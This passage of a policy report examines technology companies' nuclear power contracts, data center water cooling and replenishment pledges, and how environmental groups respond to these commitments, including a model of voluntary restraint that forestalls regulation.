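These restarts have a better claim to additionality than most solar contracts because the reactors were closed. But Palisades is reopening with state and federal money and without a technology company as its main customer. Crane or Duane Arnold might also have found other backers, so Microsoft and Google can't be sure they caused all of the new supply, although their contracts probably made the restarts much easier to finance.

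### Safety and waste

Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks the public money for restarts should go toward reducing safety risks. Most American plants date from between 1970 and 1990 and were designed for the natural disasters of that era, but climate change has since made extreme weather more frequent and severe. Lyman told the Associated Press that owners could restore the closed plants if they set the right level of safety and paid for it, but "that's not happening at this point". One of those plants, Duane Arnold, stopped operating two months earlier than planned after a violent windstorm damaged it in August 2020.

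Todd Allen, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, is more comfortable with restarts. He compared one to putting a car back on the road after a few idle years, when the driver needs a valid license and all the parts have to work. He acknowledged that a reactor is far more complicated but considers the job relatively straightforward. His argument addresses the worry about decayed equipment better than it addresses Lyman's concern, which is partly about whether the original design was strong enough.

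Combs (2026), in *Damaged nuclear fuel assembly retrieved but criticism of Palisades restart plan escalates*, reports that the nuclear regulator, the NRC, also warned the operator of Palisades about a "chilled work environment", the agency's term for a workplace where employees hesitate to raise safety concerns. That is arguably more worrying than the tilted fuel assembly, because inspectors can't watch everything and depend on workers to report problems.

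A 2025 executive order meant to speed up the NRC gave it about 12 months to decide on license renewals and 18 months to decide on new reactors. The agency completed more than 700 licensing actions that year, 90 percent of them early, while losing staff. Supporters of nuclear power can take this as evidence that the old process was needlessly slow. Critics have warned that cutting staff could compromise public safety.

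The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses* (2026) describes a public meeting in July 2026 where NRC officials tried to calm fears about the restart. Some people near the plant still remember the 1979 accident. The Federal Emergency Management Agency is reviewing emergency plans for the five counties within 10 miles of the plant and will grade a practice response in February 2027. Constellation cited a poll in which Pennsylvanians favored the restart by more than two to one, but a statewide poll is weak evidence of opinion inside the emergency zone.

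Every additional year of operation also produces spent fuel. The United States has no permanent place to put it, so it sits in temporary storage at 79 sites in 39 states. Pendleton and Schuessler (2026), in *Beyond the Hype*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubt that the technology companies' shareholders will ever pay for its disposal. Supporters can reply that the quantities are small. Each year, a reactor of Crane's size discharges roughly 20 tonnes of spent fuel and might avoid 2.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Restarts and life extensions also mostly add to existing stores. But the waste remains dangerous for many thousands of years, so its small volume may not reassure people who object to leaving it to later generations.

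### Contracts with reactors that were already running

By March 2026, according to Pendleton and Schuessler, the four largest technology companies had signed nuclear PPAs for about 6.9 gigawatts. Most of that power comes from plants that were already running when the companies signed:

| Buyer and source | New capacity (MW) | Already running (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Crane restart | 835 | 0 |
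| Google, Kairos Power small reactors | 500 | 0 |
| Meta, Vistra plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania | 433 | 2,176 |
| Meta, Clinton in Illinois | 0 | 1,121 |
| Amazon, Susquehanna in Pennsylvania | 0 | 1,900 |
| Total | 1,768 | 5,197 |

Only about a quarter of the capacity is new, and more than a quarter of that depends on a type of reactor that nobody has yet run commercially.

The complaint that technology companies are taking clean power from everyone else applies most directly to Amazon's contract with the Susquehanna nuclear plant. Amazon bought a data center campus beside the plant and wanted to connect it directly, bypassing the public grid. Federal regulators rejected the plan in November 2024 because it did not adequately protect other customers from unfair costs. In June 2025, Amazon and the plant's owner, Talen Energy, announced a contract that sends the power through the grid instead.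 Amazon can take up to 1.9 gigawatts until 2042, and deliveries are due to reach that amount by 2032.

The new arrangement deals with who pays for the grid, but it does not ease the shortage of clean power because it adds no supply. Other plants, which in Pennsylvania often burn gas, have to make up for what Amazon's data centers use. The data centers' demand causes the extra emissions, and the contract does not offset them. Talen gets a steadier income and relies less on federal tax credits, which might keep the plant open longer. Talen and Amazon are also considering small reactors in Pennsylvania but have not announced specific plans.

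Clinton is a harder case because Meta's deal leaves the grid with the same reactor it had before. Under a 20-year contract, Meta buys the certificates for the plant's carbon-free generation, while the electricity continues to go to the regional market. Constellation had planned to close Clinton in 2027 for financial reasons, and Pendleton and Schuessler credit Meta's commitment with reversing that decision. Without the planned closure, the deal would resemble buying certificates from an old dam.

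Suppose Clinton averages 1,000 megawatts over a year, Meta adds data centers that use the same amount on the same grid, and gas plants fill any gap at 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. If Clinton closes, gas has to replace the reactor and supply the data centers, so emissions rise by about 7 million tonnes a year. If the contract keeps Clinton open, gas has to supply only the data centers, which avoids half of that increase. Emissions are still about 3.5 million tonnes higher than the year before, even though Meta can report clean power for all of its new demand.

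The first comparison is the right way to judge what the contract achieved, but it depends on whether Clinton would have closed without it. Electricity has become valuable enough for Constellation to spend $1.6 billion reopening Crane, so another buyer might well have signed a contract for Clinton's power. The case for crediting a contract with the plant's clean power is therefore weaker for Clinton than for Crane, but much stronger than for a dam that nobody planned to shut.

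Meta's contract with the power company Vistra, announced in January 2026, covers 2,176 megawatts from operating reactors and 433 megawatts from uprates. Vistra still needs NRC approval to raise the plants' output and to run them longer.

### Google's uprates

Google signed a larger uprate deal in October 2026. An uprate replaces or modernizes equipment such as turbines, steam generators and digital controls so that an existing reactor produces more electricity. Constellation will uprate 11 reactors at six plants in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, adding 890 megawatts, and Google will buy power under a 20-year PPA. Constellation expects the first uprate by 2028. Corio (2026), Google's head of energy and power, writes that the full 890 megawatts will be available before the end of 2032.

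At 90 percent of maximum output, the uprates would generate about 7 million megawatt-hours a year, roughly the same as Crane. They need no new site and avoid much of the wait for a grid connection, but Constellation plans to invest more than $4.3 billion in them, or about $4.8 million per megawatt, compared with $1.9 million at Crane.

Corio argues that Google's long-term purchase gives Constellation the certainty it needs to invest, and that other customers will pay none of the cost. The first claim is plausible for a project of this size. But the federal government wants 5 gigawatts of extra capacity from existing plants by 2030 and is lending billions of dollars for such upgrades, so Constellation might have done some of this work without Google.

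Google also agreed to buy 2,700 megawatts from Constellation's existing plants for 15 years, according to World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026). The purchase is three times the size of the uprates but adds no capacity. Constellation argues that guaranteed income keeps the plants economically viable. That argument is weaker here than at Clinton unless Constellation was about to close some of these plants.

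Several smaller deals came around the same time. Amazon signed a contract that supports 190 megawatts of uprates and a longer life for the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, and Google agreed to support about 96 megawatts of uprates in Georgia. Oracle plans to buy part of the output of Wisconsin's Point Beach plant if state regulators approve. Oracle says the purchase would benefit other customers by absorbing about $300 million of the plant's rising costs.

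Pendleton and Schuessler's tables leave out Duane Arnold and predate the October deals. With those American projects added, the power purchase agreements support about 3.6 gigawatts of new capacity and at least 7.9 gigawatts from plants already running.

### Small reactors

Technology companies' partnerships with developers of small reactors, which Pendleton and Schuessler count separately, could provide another 6.1 gigawatts by the mid-2030s, all of it new. Meta accounts for 4 gigawatts, with up to 2.8 from TerraPower and up to 1.2 from Oklo, which plans to build many 75-megawatt reactors in Ohio. Google's 1.8 gigawatts would come from three sites that the developer Elementl will prepare before choosing a reactor design. Amazon has invested in X-energy and plans four of its 80-megawatt reactors in Washington State.

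The companies have disclosed few financial terms, and the partnerships generally involve modest investments or promises to buy power later. A promise to buy helps a developer raise money, but the buyer loses little if the reactor never runs. The most recent large reactors in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, were seven years late and far over budget. Developers hope to avoid such delays and overruns by building small reactors in factories, but the savings depend on orders for many identical units, which technology companies have not yet placed.

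Some of these projects now have construction permits. Google's partner Kairos Power has one for its Hermes 2 reactor in Tennessee, which should supply up to 50 megawatts from 2030. In November 2026, X-energy won approval to build reactors that will provide power and heat for a Dow chemical plant, according to Canary Media's *Another novel nuclear project gets green light to start construction*. NRC (2026) counted this approval as the third construction permit for an advanced reactor that year.

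New reactor designs also raise a security objection that does not apply to Crane or Clinton. Several need uranium enriched well beyond the level in ordinary reactor fuel, which makes it a greater proliferation concern. Oklo plans to use fuel recovered from other reactors' waste. Recovering it can reduce the volume of long-lived waste, but it also yields material that a country could use in weapons. Pendleton and Schuessler see no sign in the technology companies' public disclosures that the companies have considered these risks.

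Even if every project in their inventory succeeds, the 13 gigawatts would generate about 102 terawatt-hours a year, less than a fifth of the roughly 560 they project data centers will need in 2035. Without the plants that were already running, the total falls to about 61 terawatt-hours, or 11 percent of that demand. Much of the rest may come from gas, since American utilities' long-term plans include 100 gigawatts of new gas capacity through 2035. Solar is growing faster than nuclear. Developers planned to add 43.4 gigawatts of solar in 2026, more than three times the capacity of all the nuclear deals. Solar panels average only about a quarter of their maximum output, but one year's additions would still generate nearly as much electricity as the entire nuclear inventory.

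## Water recycling and replenishment pledges

Clean-power contracts do not reduce the water that data centers use for cooling, and this water use is one of the most common complaints about them. In *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) sorted arguments against data centers on Reddit. The largest group, at 43 percent, concerned the use and scarcity of resources such as water and power. Technology companies have responded by changing how they cool their buildings, switching some of them to treated wastewater, and paying for replenishment projects, which return or save water elsewhere.

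A river basin can run short of water even if data centers use little nationally. Google points out that American data centers use less than 1 percent of the water Americans put on their lawns, but Microsoft takes half its water from areas under high water stress, according to its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026).

### Cooling methods

Each liter of water that evaporates carries off about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so evaporation can cool a building with little electricity. In a cooling tower, warm water from the data center trickles through moving air. Some of it evaporates, which cools the rest, and the cooled water returns to the data center. Minerals build up as the water evaporates, so the operator regularly drains some of the water to the sewer and adds fresh water. A Microsoft data center with cooling towers uses 750 to 1,150 million liters a year, according to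 company engineering executives Priest and Solomon in *Inside Microsoft’s two-decade push to cut water intensity while scaling for growth*.

Most of Microsoft's existing data centers use outside air for cooling. Fans blow it past the computers, and the system evaporates water only when the air is hotter than 85 degrees Fahrenheit. These sites use between zero and 300 million liters a year, depending on the climate.

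AI chips produce too much heat in too small a space for air alone to cool them, so newer sites pump liquid to the chips and back in a closed loop. The loop needs little water after the first filling, but the heat still has to leave the building. If a cooling tower removes it, the site evaporates water as before. Microsoft's new AI design uses chillers, which work like large refrigerators. Meta's typical design uses dry coolers, which blow outdoor air over the pipes, according to the company's *Advancing Water Stewardship in Our Data Center Communities* (2025). Neither evaporates water, but both generally need more electricity than a cooling tower.

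A company can also keep evaporating water but stop using drinking water. At Google's site in Douglas County, Georgia, only 3 percent of the 1.6 billion liters withdrawn in 2021 was drinking water, Trellis reports. The rest was treated wastewater. Microsoft gets 74 percent of its water from recycled or other non-drinkable sources in Quincy, Washington, and 99 percent in Singapore. This relieves the local drinking-water system, but evaporating wastewater can leave less water for people downstream, because a treatment plant would often have released it into a river.

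### Withdrawal, consumption and power plants

Withdrawal is all the water a site takes in, and consumption is the part that does not return, mostly because it evaporates. In the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, Microsoft withdrew 13.3 billion liters, sent 5.1 billion to municipal treatment plants and consumed 8.2 billion. Consumption better measures how much water a river basin loses, but withdrawal matters more to the local utility, which has to pump and treat every liter.

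Neither figure includes the water used by the power plants that supply the site. Rottenberg and colleagues cite International Energy Agency estimates of data centers' worldwide water use that include power generation and chip manufacturing. Withdrawals were about 5,500 billion liters in 2023. Consumption was about 560 billion liters and could reach 1,200 billion in 2030. Withdrawals far exceed consumption mainly because many power plants draw river water for cooling and return nearly all of it, somewhat warmer.

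Power plants with cooling towers return much less of the water they withdraw. A gas plant of this kind typically evaporates about 0.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, and a coal or nuclear plant about 2.5. Wind and solar farms use almost none. At the nuclear rate, the restarted Crane reactor would evaporate about 17.5 billion liters a year, more than Microsoft withdraws worldwide. Crane's water would come from the Susquehanna, a large river that can supply it more easily than a desert aquifer could. Still, a contract that lowers a company's carbon emissions can increase the water used on its behalf.

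### Trading water for electricity

Microsoft expects its closed-loop design to save more than 125 million liters of water a year at each data center, according to its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026). Google estimates that in many places, water cooling reduces a data center's energy use by about 10 percent compared with air cooling. Together, the two figures give a rough idea of how much extra energy it takes to save that water.

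Without a closed-loop system, a data center drawing a constant 50 megawatts would use about 118 million liters of water a year at Microsoft's average of 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour, which is close to the promised saving.

Closed-loop site: 50 megawatts × 8,760 hours = 438,000 megawatt-hours

Water-cooled site with the same computers: 438,000 × 0.9 = 394,200 megawatt-hours

Extra electricity: 43,800 megawatt-hours

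How much of the saving survives depends on where the extra electricity comes from:

| Source of the extra electricity | Water evaporated at the plant (million liters) | Net saving (million liters) |
|---|---|---|
| Wind or solar | About 0 | About 125 |
| Gas plant with cooling towers | 35 | 90 |
| Coal or nuclear plant with cooling towers | 110 | 15 |

The saving would disappear if the power plants evaporated more than about 2.9 liters per kilowatt-hour. That threshold would be lower in a cool climate, where cooling with outside air needs little water anyway. If a 100-megawatt site saved the same 125 million liters, generating the coal power for its extra cooling would evaporate about 219 million liters.

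The 10 percent figure may overstate the penalty for new AI data centers. Fairly warm liquid can still cool chips effectively, so chillers do less work, and Microsoft's latest design sends colder liquid only to the equipment that needs it. Microsoft's and Google's averages also suggest a somewhat smaller penalty. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. Microsoft's average is 1.17, while Google's is 1.09, according to Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society*. Microsoft therefore uses about 7 percent more electricity for the same computing load, but Google consumes about five times as much water. Other differences between the companies' buildings probably explain part of both gaps.

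The extra electricity used by the closed-loop site in the example would also add about 17,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if it came from gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Google acknowledges that water cooling increases its water footprint but plans to keep using it in some regions while electricity grids are still getting cleaner. Where a water source is at high risk of depletion, Google chooses air cooling or recycled water instead. That can be the right choice even when the net water saving is small, because the power plant may draw from a large river while the data center draws from a shrinking aquifer.

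A data center with closed-loop cooling can still consume water through the power plants that supply it. If gas plants with cooling towers supplied all 438,000 megawatt-hours, they would evaporate about 350 million liters a year, nearly three times what the closed-loop design saves on site.

### What the companies have promised

Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta all promise to return more water than they use by 2030, but they define use differently. Amazon's *Water Positive Methodology* (2026) covers the data centers it owns or leases and the space it rents in other companies' buildings. Meta's *Our approach to water restoration* (2026) covers only sites that Meta owns. Google's target is an average across its offices and data centers (Varghese, *Investing in a water-secure future for all*, 2026).

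| Company | Promise for 2030 | Where it applies | Latest reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Replenish more than it withdraws | Worldwide, including leased data centers | Withdrew 13.3 billion liters and replenished 14.3 billion |
| Google | Replenish more freshwater than it consumes | Average across offices and data centers | Replenished 29 billion liters, or 78 percent of freshwater consumption |
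| Amazon | Return more than its data centers withdraw | Worldwide, and in each water-scarce basin where it withdraws over 95 million liters a year | 75 percent of the way |
| Meta | Restore 200 percent of consumption in high-stress areas and 100 percent in medium-stress areas | Owned sites | Restored 11 billion liters |

Microsoft recently made its target harder by measuring replenishment against withdrawals instead of consumption. It met the target for the first time in fiscal 2025, after more than doubling its replenishment in a year. Its withdrawals have nearly doubled since 2020, so it will have to fund more projects as it grows to keep meeting the target. Microsoft also aims to reduce the water it uses per unit of electricity by 40 percent between 2022 and 2030, and has managed 25 percent so far. That target doesn't limit total water use, and Microsoft's withdrawals rose by about half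 over roughly the same period.

Google's water consumption rose 34 percent in 2025, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Google expects its current projects to replenish about 72 billion liters a year by 2030, roughly twice its freshwater consumption in 2025, according to its *2026 Environmental Report* (2026). If that consumption kept growing by a third each year, it would pass 72 billion liters in 2028.

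Amazon's data centers withdrew about 9.5 billion liters of water in 2025, the first annual figure the company has published, according to Trellis' *Behind Amazon’s industry-leading water efficiency score*. Amazon also reports that its active projects returned 9.4 billion liters. That looks like nearly 100 percent of the target, but the company puts its progress at only 75 percent, possibly because of the separate tests for water-scarce basins. In 2025, Amazon met an earlier goal for all its operations in India, due in 2027, by returning 120 percent of the water it used there, according to Invezz's *Amazon achieves water positive status in India amid data centre scrutiny* (2026).

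OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so those companies' pledges already cover some of the water ChatGPT and Claude use.

### Restoring water in another basin

A worldwide target for replenishing water has a weakness that a worldwide carbon target does not, because water restored in Mexico doesn't help a town in Washington State.

Microsoft reports that in fiscal 2025 its data centers in Quincy, in the dry interior of Washington State, withdrew 1,292 million liters of water, while its projects there replenished 833 million. In Querétaro, Mexico, its data centers withdrew 19 million liters and its projects replenished 1,119 million. The surplus in Querétaro is more than twice the shortfall in Quincy, so it offsets that shortfall in the worldwide total. At 11 other places that Microsoft considers priorities, including Chicago and Jakarta, its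 projects had not yet returned any water. Microsoft expects them to do so by 2030.

Microsoft's water use in Quincy looks worse in the raw numbers than it is. About three-quarters of that water is recycled or otherwise undrinkable, so replenishment more than covers the drinking water the company takes. In Phoenix, where water is also scarce, Microsoft replenished nearly three times what it withdrew.

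Microsoft concedes that replenishing enough water worldwide is "not enough" and aims to replenish more than it withdraws in each priority region. It also argues that some places do not need replenishment, which is reasonable for a data center beside a large, healthy river but leaves Microsoft to decide which places count as priorities. Amazon's rule is better because the company has to meet its target separately in each water-scarce basin where it withdraws a lot of water. Amazon also prefers projects near the point of withdrawal, but it may look further away when closer ones are not reasonably available.

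Meta requires a water restoration project to be physically connected to the water its data center uses, but the two can be far apart. About a quarter of the water it restored in 2025 for its data center in Mesa, Arizona, came from projects in Wyoming and New Mexico. Meta says it considers where a site's supply originates because dams, reservoirs and canals carry water over long distances. The Wyoming project is on the Green River, which flows into the Colorado, a major source of water for Arizona. Water that a Wyoming rancher leaves in the river could therefore reach Mesa if no one else takes it along the way.

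Even a nearby project may not replace the water a data center consumes. Companies count several kinds of benefit in liters, including cleaner water and better access to it. One of Meta's projects brings running water to Navajo families, about a third of whom have none at home. This is worthwhile, but it does not put water back into an aquifer. Annual totals also leave out timing, as they do when companies match their electricity use with solar power. Evaporative cooling needs the most water in hot weather, when rivers are often low, but an annual total can include water that a wetland stored during spring floods.

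Additionality is as hard to establish for water as for electricity. Amazon funds only projects that it believes would not happen without its support, and outside experts estimate how much water each project provides. Where they cannot measure the flow, they use models of rainfall and soil. Meta's nature-based projects typically earn credit for about 10 years, but a data center may well run longer.

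### Limits on computing

None of the four companies' pledges caps computing at a site. A company that uses more water to train larger models can still meet its replenishment target by funding more projects. An intensity target allows total water use to grow with electricity use, and closed-loop cooling lets a company add chips without evaporating more water on site.

However, closed-loop cooling can reduce computing capacity where electricity is the limit. In the 50-megawatt example, the extra cooling takes about 5 megawatts, which could run about 11 percent more computers at a water-cooled site. An environmental demand to save water could therefore slow AI slightly at a site that can't get more power.

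A legal cap on water would be stricter than any of these pledges. Mesa, Avondale and Phoenix, all in Arizona, limit industrial water use, according to Quartz (2026). A data center that relies on evaporative cooling could reach such a limit and have to stop growing, but its owner could switch to closed-loop cooling, find reclaimed water where the rules allow it, or use less water per unit of computing. Priest and Solomon report that better controls reduced water use per kilowatt-hour at Microsoft's Phoenix data centers by 23 percent in a year. That improvement alone would allow about 30 percent more computing under a fixed water allowance.

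## Which environmental demands clean power can meet

A company can settle a dispute with a clean-power contract or a water pledge only if the objectors want cleaner power or less water use. Environmental groups make several demands, a few of which would limit computing even if a company fully met them.

### Conditions, intensity targets and caps

Many groups want conditions on how data centers get their power. In *At the Crossroads*, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a large legal and policy group, calls for giving priority to data centers that match their demand hour by hour with additional zero-emission power that can reach them. A company can meet this condition at any scale if it can find enough qualifying power.

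An intensity target limits harm per unit of energy or computing. Heatmap's *Democrats’ Growing Divide Over Data Centers* reports that Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, has offered faster permits to developers who follow a set of principles. One principle is that a data center should get at least a third of its power from clean sources by 2035. A 300-megawatt data center could comply while using 200 megawatts of fossil power, and if it expanded to 900 megawatts, it could use 600.

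An absolute cap limits total emissions or electricity use, regardless of how much computing is done. A company can keep growing under a cap on carbon emissions if it buys carbon-free power, but a cap on electricity stops it from adding load even if all its power is clean. The Green Screen Coalition wants governments to impose moratoria or caps on data centers' energy demand, and to put schools, hospitals and households first where electricity is short.

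Some critics oppose the growth of AI itself. They object to what the computers do, so the source of the electricity makes no difference to them.

*The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a blog post from the research group AI Impacts, sorts environmentalists by their attitude to abundant energy. "Clean fossil fuel" environmentalists accept coal, oil and gas but try to make them less damaging. They might welcome the Illinois gas plant with carbon capture from which Google plans to buy power. "Alternative energy" environmentalists want plenty of non-fossil energy, and a new solar farm or reactor might satisfy them. "De-growth" environmentalists want less economic activity overall, so none of these projects would satisfy them. The post describes the alternative-energy camp as probably the most influential. If so, much of the movement could in principle accept a data center that runs on clean power.

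The typology fits data centers imperfectly. It puts supporters of renewables and supporters of nuclear power in one category, but the Green Screen Coalition calls nuclear energy largely "a dangerous distraction", so a contract with a restarted reactor would not satisfy its signers. The typology also omits people who would welcome unlimited solar power but don't want AI companies to have it.

### A data center with no emissions, water use or effect on bills

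The national offices of NRDC and the Sierra Club would have little left to oppose in a data center that caused no emissions, used no fresh water and left everyone else's electricity bill unchanged. McKenna Beck, lead author of the NRDC report, said that with the right policies "we can have the data centers the technology industry wants". Jeremy Fisher of the Sierra Club told Yoder (*Climate Activists Take on a New Foe*, 2026) that data centers "can and should be powered with renewable energy".

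Land conservation groups might still object. In October 2026 the Wilderness Society called for a moratorium on data centers on public land, where companies have proposed sites covering tens of thousands of acres. Its policy director, Dan Hartinger, said in Heatmap's *Why the Wilderness Society Backs a Data Center Moratorium* (2026) that the group's mission concerns public lands, not the broader debate about AI data centers. A company could satisfy the group by building elsewhere. Clean power could make land disputes worse, because averaging one gigawatt from solar takes about 4,000 megawatts of panels. At a typical five acres or more per megawatt, those panels would cover at least 20,000 acres.

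In the 2026 resolution *Data Centers*, members of the National Wildlife Federation asked officials to keep data centers out of rare habitats and wildlife corridors, and raised concerns about how noise and light affect animals. They also want companies to bring their own new clean energy, which they abbreviate to BYONCE.

Other objections concern money and secrecy. The Georgia chapter of the Sierra Club (2026) wants to end a state tax exemption for data centers and ban non-disclosure agreements about proposed sites. The exemption will cost an estimated $3 billion in the 2027 fiscal year, and a data center could receive it even if it ran entirely on wind power.

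Some critics would dispute that the imaginary data center is clean. Thomas Meyer of Food & Water Watch told Yoder that clean power doesn't solve the problem, citing an Oregon solar farm that Amazon won at auction over the utility Puget Sound Energy. "You haven't grown the pie," he said. "You've just shifted it from one place to another." Power from a solar farm that wouldn't otherwise have been built would answer this objection, unless that farm took a site or a grid connection that another clean project needed.

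People who object to AI itself would remain opposed. Food & Water Watch organized a December 2025 letter to Congress whose signers named social instability and economic concentration among AI's harms. Saul Levin, who helps data center opponents organize, told Yoder that local campaigns often combine people worried about the climate, people who think the building will be ugly and people who "hate AI". If the data center were clean, such a campaign would probably lose only the people worried about the climate.

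### Who has asked for a halt

More than 230 groups signed the December letter, according to a later count by Food & Water Watch. They include Greenpeace USA, Friends of the Earth US and several anti-nuclear groups, such as the Ohio Nuclear Free Network. The Sierra Club, NRDC, Earthjustice and the Nature Conservancy are not on the list. Yoder found that the Sierra Club, NRDC and the Nature Conservancy were also missing from the larger letter of June 2026.

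Meyer suggested that big environmental groups take their cues from Democratic politicians, many of whom have been friendly to data centers. He leads a rival campaign, so his account of their motives calls for some caution. The Illinois Environmental Council backs a state bill to regulate data centers instead of a moratorium, and its Hannah Flath gave Heatmap a more practical reason: "We just don't think it is politically feasible." NRDC and the Sierra Club also appear to believe that data centers can run cleanly, which is reason enough not to ask for a national halt.

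The division between national groups and their local branches has since become less clear. The Nature Conservancy's representatives in New Jersey joined a call for a state moratorium. Sierra Club chapters have asked for pauses in Georgia, Virginia and, according to Sierra Club's *San Jose Considering Wave of AI Data Center Developments* (2026), around San Jose. The national organization, however, campaigns for fair cost-sharing and rules on connecting data centers to the grid. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, welcomed a one-year pause on certain state permits for AI data centers in New York, but called the governor's order "just a start" and wants binding rules to follow.

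The Georgia chapter wants construction to stop until the state adopts a long list of safeguards. It wants clean energy to meet all growth in data centers' electricity demand, and clean power and batteries to replace diesel backup generators. Power contracts and batteries could meet those conditions, but not the ones for public reporting, Georgian contractors and a community investment of at least $1 million per megawatt, or $1 billion for a one-gigawatt site. A company that met every condition could build as many data centers as it could afford.

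The December letter also called for a halt only until Congress adopts "adequate regulations". An advocate at Public Citizen, a consumer group, told Heatmap that a big reason for a moratorium is to put requirements in place. Yet Food & Water Watch, which organized the letter, questions whether the industry can operate responsibly at all. Groups that sign the same letter can therefore disagree about whether even a well-regulated data center is acceptable.

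### How groups have reacted to concessions

Food & Water Watch called Shapiro's principles for Pennsylvania "a naive effort to placate widespread data center opposition" and said, "It won't work." But the clean-power principle set a weak standard of one-third. Non-emitting sources already supply about 42 percent of US electricity, so a data center on an average grid could meet the standard without buying any extra clean power. Two years earlier, Shapiro had wanted utilities to get at least half their electricity from carbon-free sources by the same date. A group willing to accept a strong standard could reasonably have rejected this one.

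In March 2026, seven technology companies signed a White House pledge to protect households from the cost of powering data centers. Wenonah Hauter, the founder of Food & Water Watch, dismissed the event as "hollow platitudes" in the group's *Comprehensive Report Details Case for Nationwide Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2026). In Sierra Club's *Tech Companies Take Baby Steps to Address Affordability*, Fisher called the pledge "a pinky promise, nothing more". The Sierra Club complained that the pledge did not call on states to set firm rules and did nothing about pollution. When more companies joined in July, the group's climate policy director called it a "paper-thin commitment" in *Utilities & Big Tech Pay Lip Service, “Pledge” to Keep Costs Down*.

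The pledge concerned electricity bills, so these reactions are poor evidence of how either group would treat a signed contract for new clean power. They do suggest that the Sierra Club cares a great deal about enforcement. Food & Water Watch is harder to satisfy, since it also rejected proposed legislation. Its *200+ Groups to Congress* calls the Ratepayer Protection Act a "false solution" and a handout to the industry.

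None of these groups appears to have dropped its opposition to a data center in return for a clean-power or water commitment, although some local settlements may have gone unnoticed. There are precedents in other industries. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, a study of activist pressure on companies, describes how the retailer Staples stopped buying from the paper company APP and resumed after APP pledged to preserve forests. Staples agreed to work with Greenpeace to monitor the pledge, but another group, the Rainforest Action Network, kept protesting at Staples stores.

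The protests made Greenpeace a more attractive partner for Staples, an example of what researchers call the radical flank effect. Something similar may be happening with data centers. Flath said the growing push for moratoria puts pressure on Illinois legislators, and her group offers them "a middle ground solution". A clean-power deal could satisfy the Illinois Environmental Council without ending Food & Water Watch's campaign.

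### Restraint that prevents regulation

Companies may not need to satisfy their opponents completely. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998; published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2000) models firms that clean up just enough that their opponents don't find it worth organizing for regulation.

In the model, the firms first choose a voluntary cut in pollution. Consumers then decide whether to campaign for regulation. A campaign has a fixed cost, because people have to learn about the problem and agree on a strategy, and it also takes money for lobbying. If consumers go ahead, the firms lobby against them and the government decides how much further to cut. Consumers stay home if:

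A(V) ≥ C(V) − f

V is the voluntary cut, A(V) is what consumers gain by accepting it, C(V) is what they gain by campaigning, minus what they spend on lobbying, and f is the fixed cost of organizing. The firms choose the smallest V that keeps consumers from campaigning, as long as it costs the firms less than a political fight.

Suppose opponents value each percentage point of pollution reduction at $1 million. If the firms do nothing, a campaign would win a 60 percent cut at a cost of $20 million for lobbying and $12 million for organizing. If the firms cut some pollution voluntarily, the final reduction would be somewhat deeper and the lobbying somewhat cheaper, as Maxwell and colleagues find under certain conditions.

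| Voluntary cut | Gain from accepting it ($ million) | Total cut after a campaign | Lobbying cost ($ million) | Gain from campaigning, after all costs ($ million) | Opponents' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60% | 20 | 28 | Campaign |
| 20% | 20 | 64% | 18 | 34 | Campaign |
| 40% | 40 | 68% | 16 | 40 | Stay home |

The firms avoid regulation by cutting pollution 40 percent. If they had done nothing, a campaign would have forced them to cut it 60 percent. Their opponents are also better off, because they get $40 million of benefit without a campaign instead of $28 million after one. But pollution is higher than it would have been under regulation.

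The cut the firms would offer depends heavily on how much it costs opponents to organize. If that cost fell from $12 million to $5 million, the firms would have to offer a 50 percent cut. If it rose to $40 million, opponents wouldn't organize even without a cut, so the firms would offer nothing. If organizing became very cheap, the cut needed to prevent a campaign might cost the firms more than fighting one, and they might stop offering cuts.

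Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on 17 toxic chemicals. American factories cut releases of these chemicals by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992, although the chemicals were unregulated at the time. States with more Sierra Club and NRDC members per person had lower releases per dollar of industrial output. The economists adjusted for the possibility that pollution affects membership, but states with many members may differ in other ways.

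Experiments provide more direct evidence. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018), voters, activists and government officials were less inclined to seek strict regulation after learning about companies' fairly modest voluntary environmental programs, especially when every company in the industry took part. However, two studies in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* found that announcing a corporate change can increase public support for a law requiring it, depending on people's politics.

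### How well the model fits data centers

Maxwell and colleagues assume that a firm cannot reverse its voluntary cut. A 20-year contract that pays to reopen a reactor comes close to meeting that assumption, but the White House pledge does not. Opponents have no reason to stop campaigning if they expect a company to abandon its promise once they do, which is essentially the Sierra Club's complaint. Under the model, signed contracts are therefore more likely than pledges to prevent regulation.

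The model also assumes that all opponents are identical. Someone who wants less AI may place no value on lower emissions, so no voluntary cut would persuade that person not to campaign, even if it satisfied NRDC.

The model also assumes that firms act before their opponents organize and that the firms know what organizing would cost. But data center opponents have already paid much of that cost. Food & Water Watch announced a national coalition in June 2026 to share resources among state and local campaigns, and Levin's group chat connects about 350 people in 40 states. If opponents in the example had already spent their $12 million, the firms would have to offer a cut of about 57 percent instead of 40.

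The model also has a fixed number of firms and a single decision about pollution, but the industry is growing. A company that cut emissions at each site by 40 percent and then doubled the number of sites would emit 20 percent more in total. Opponents who had accepted the 40 percent cut might then start a campaign. Thomas Lyon, one of the model's creators, similarly argues in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003) that activists who accept voluntary action can still press for more later, using the resources they saved.

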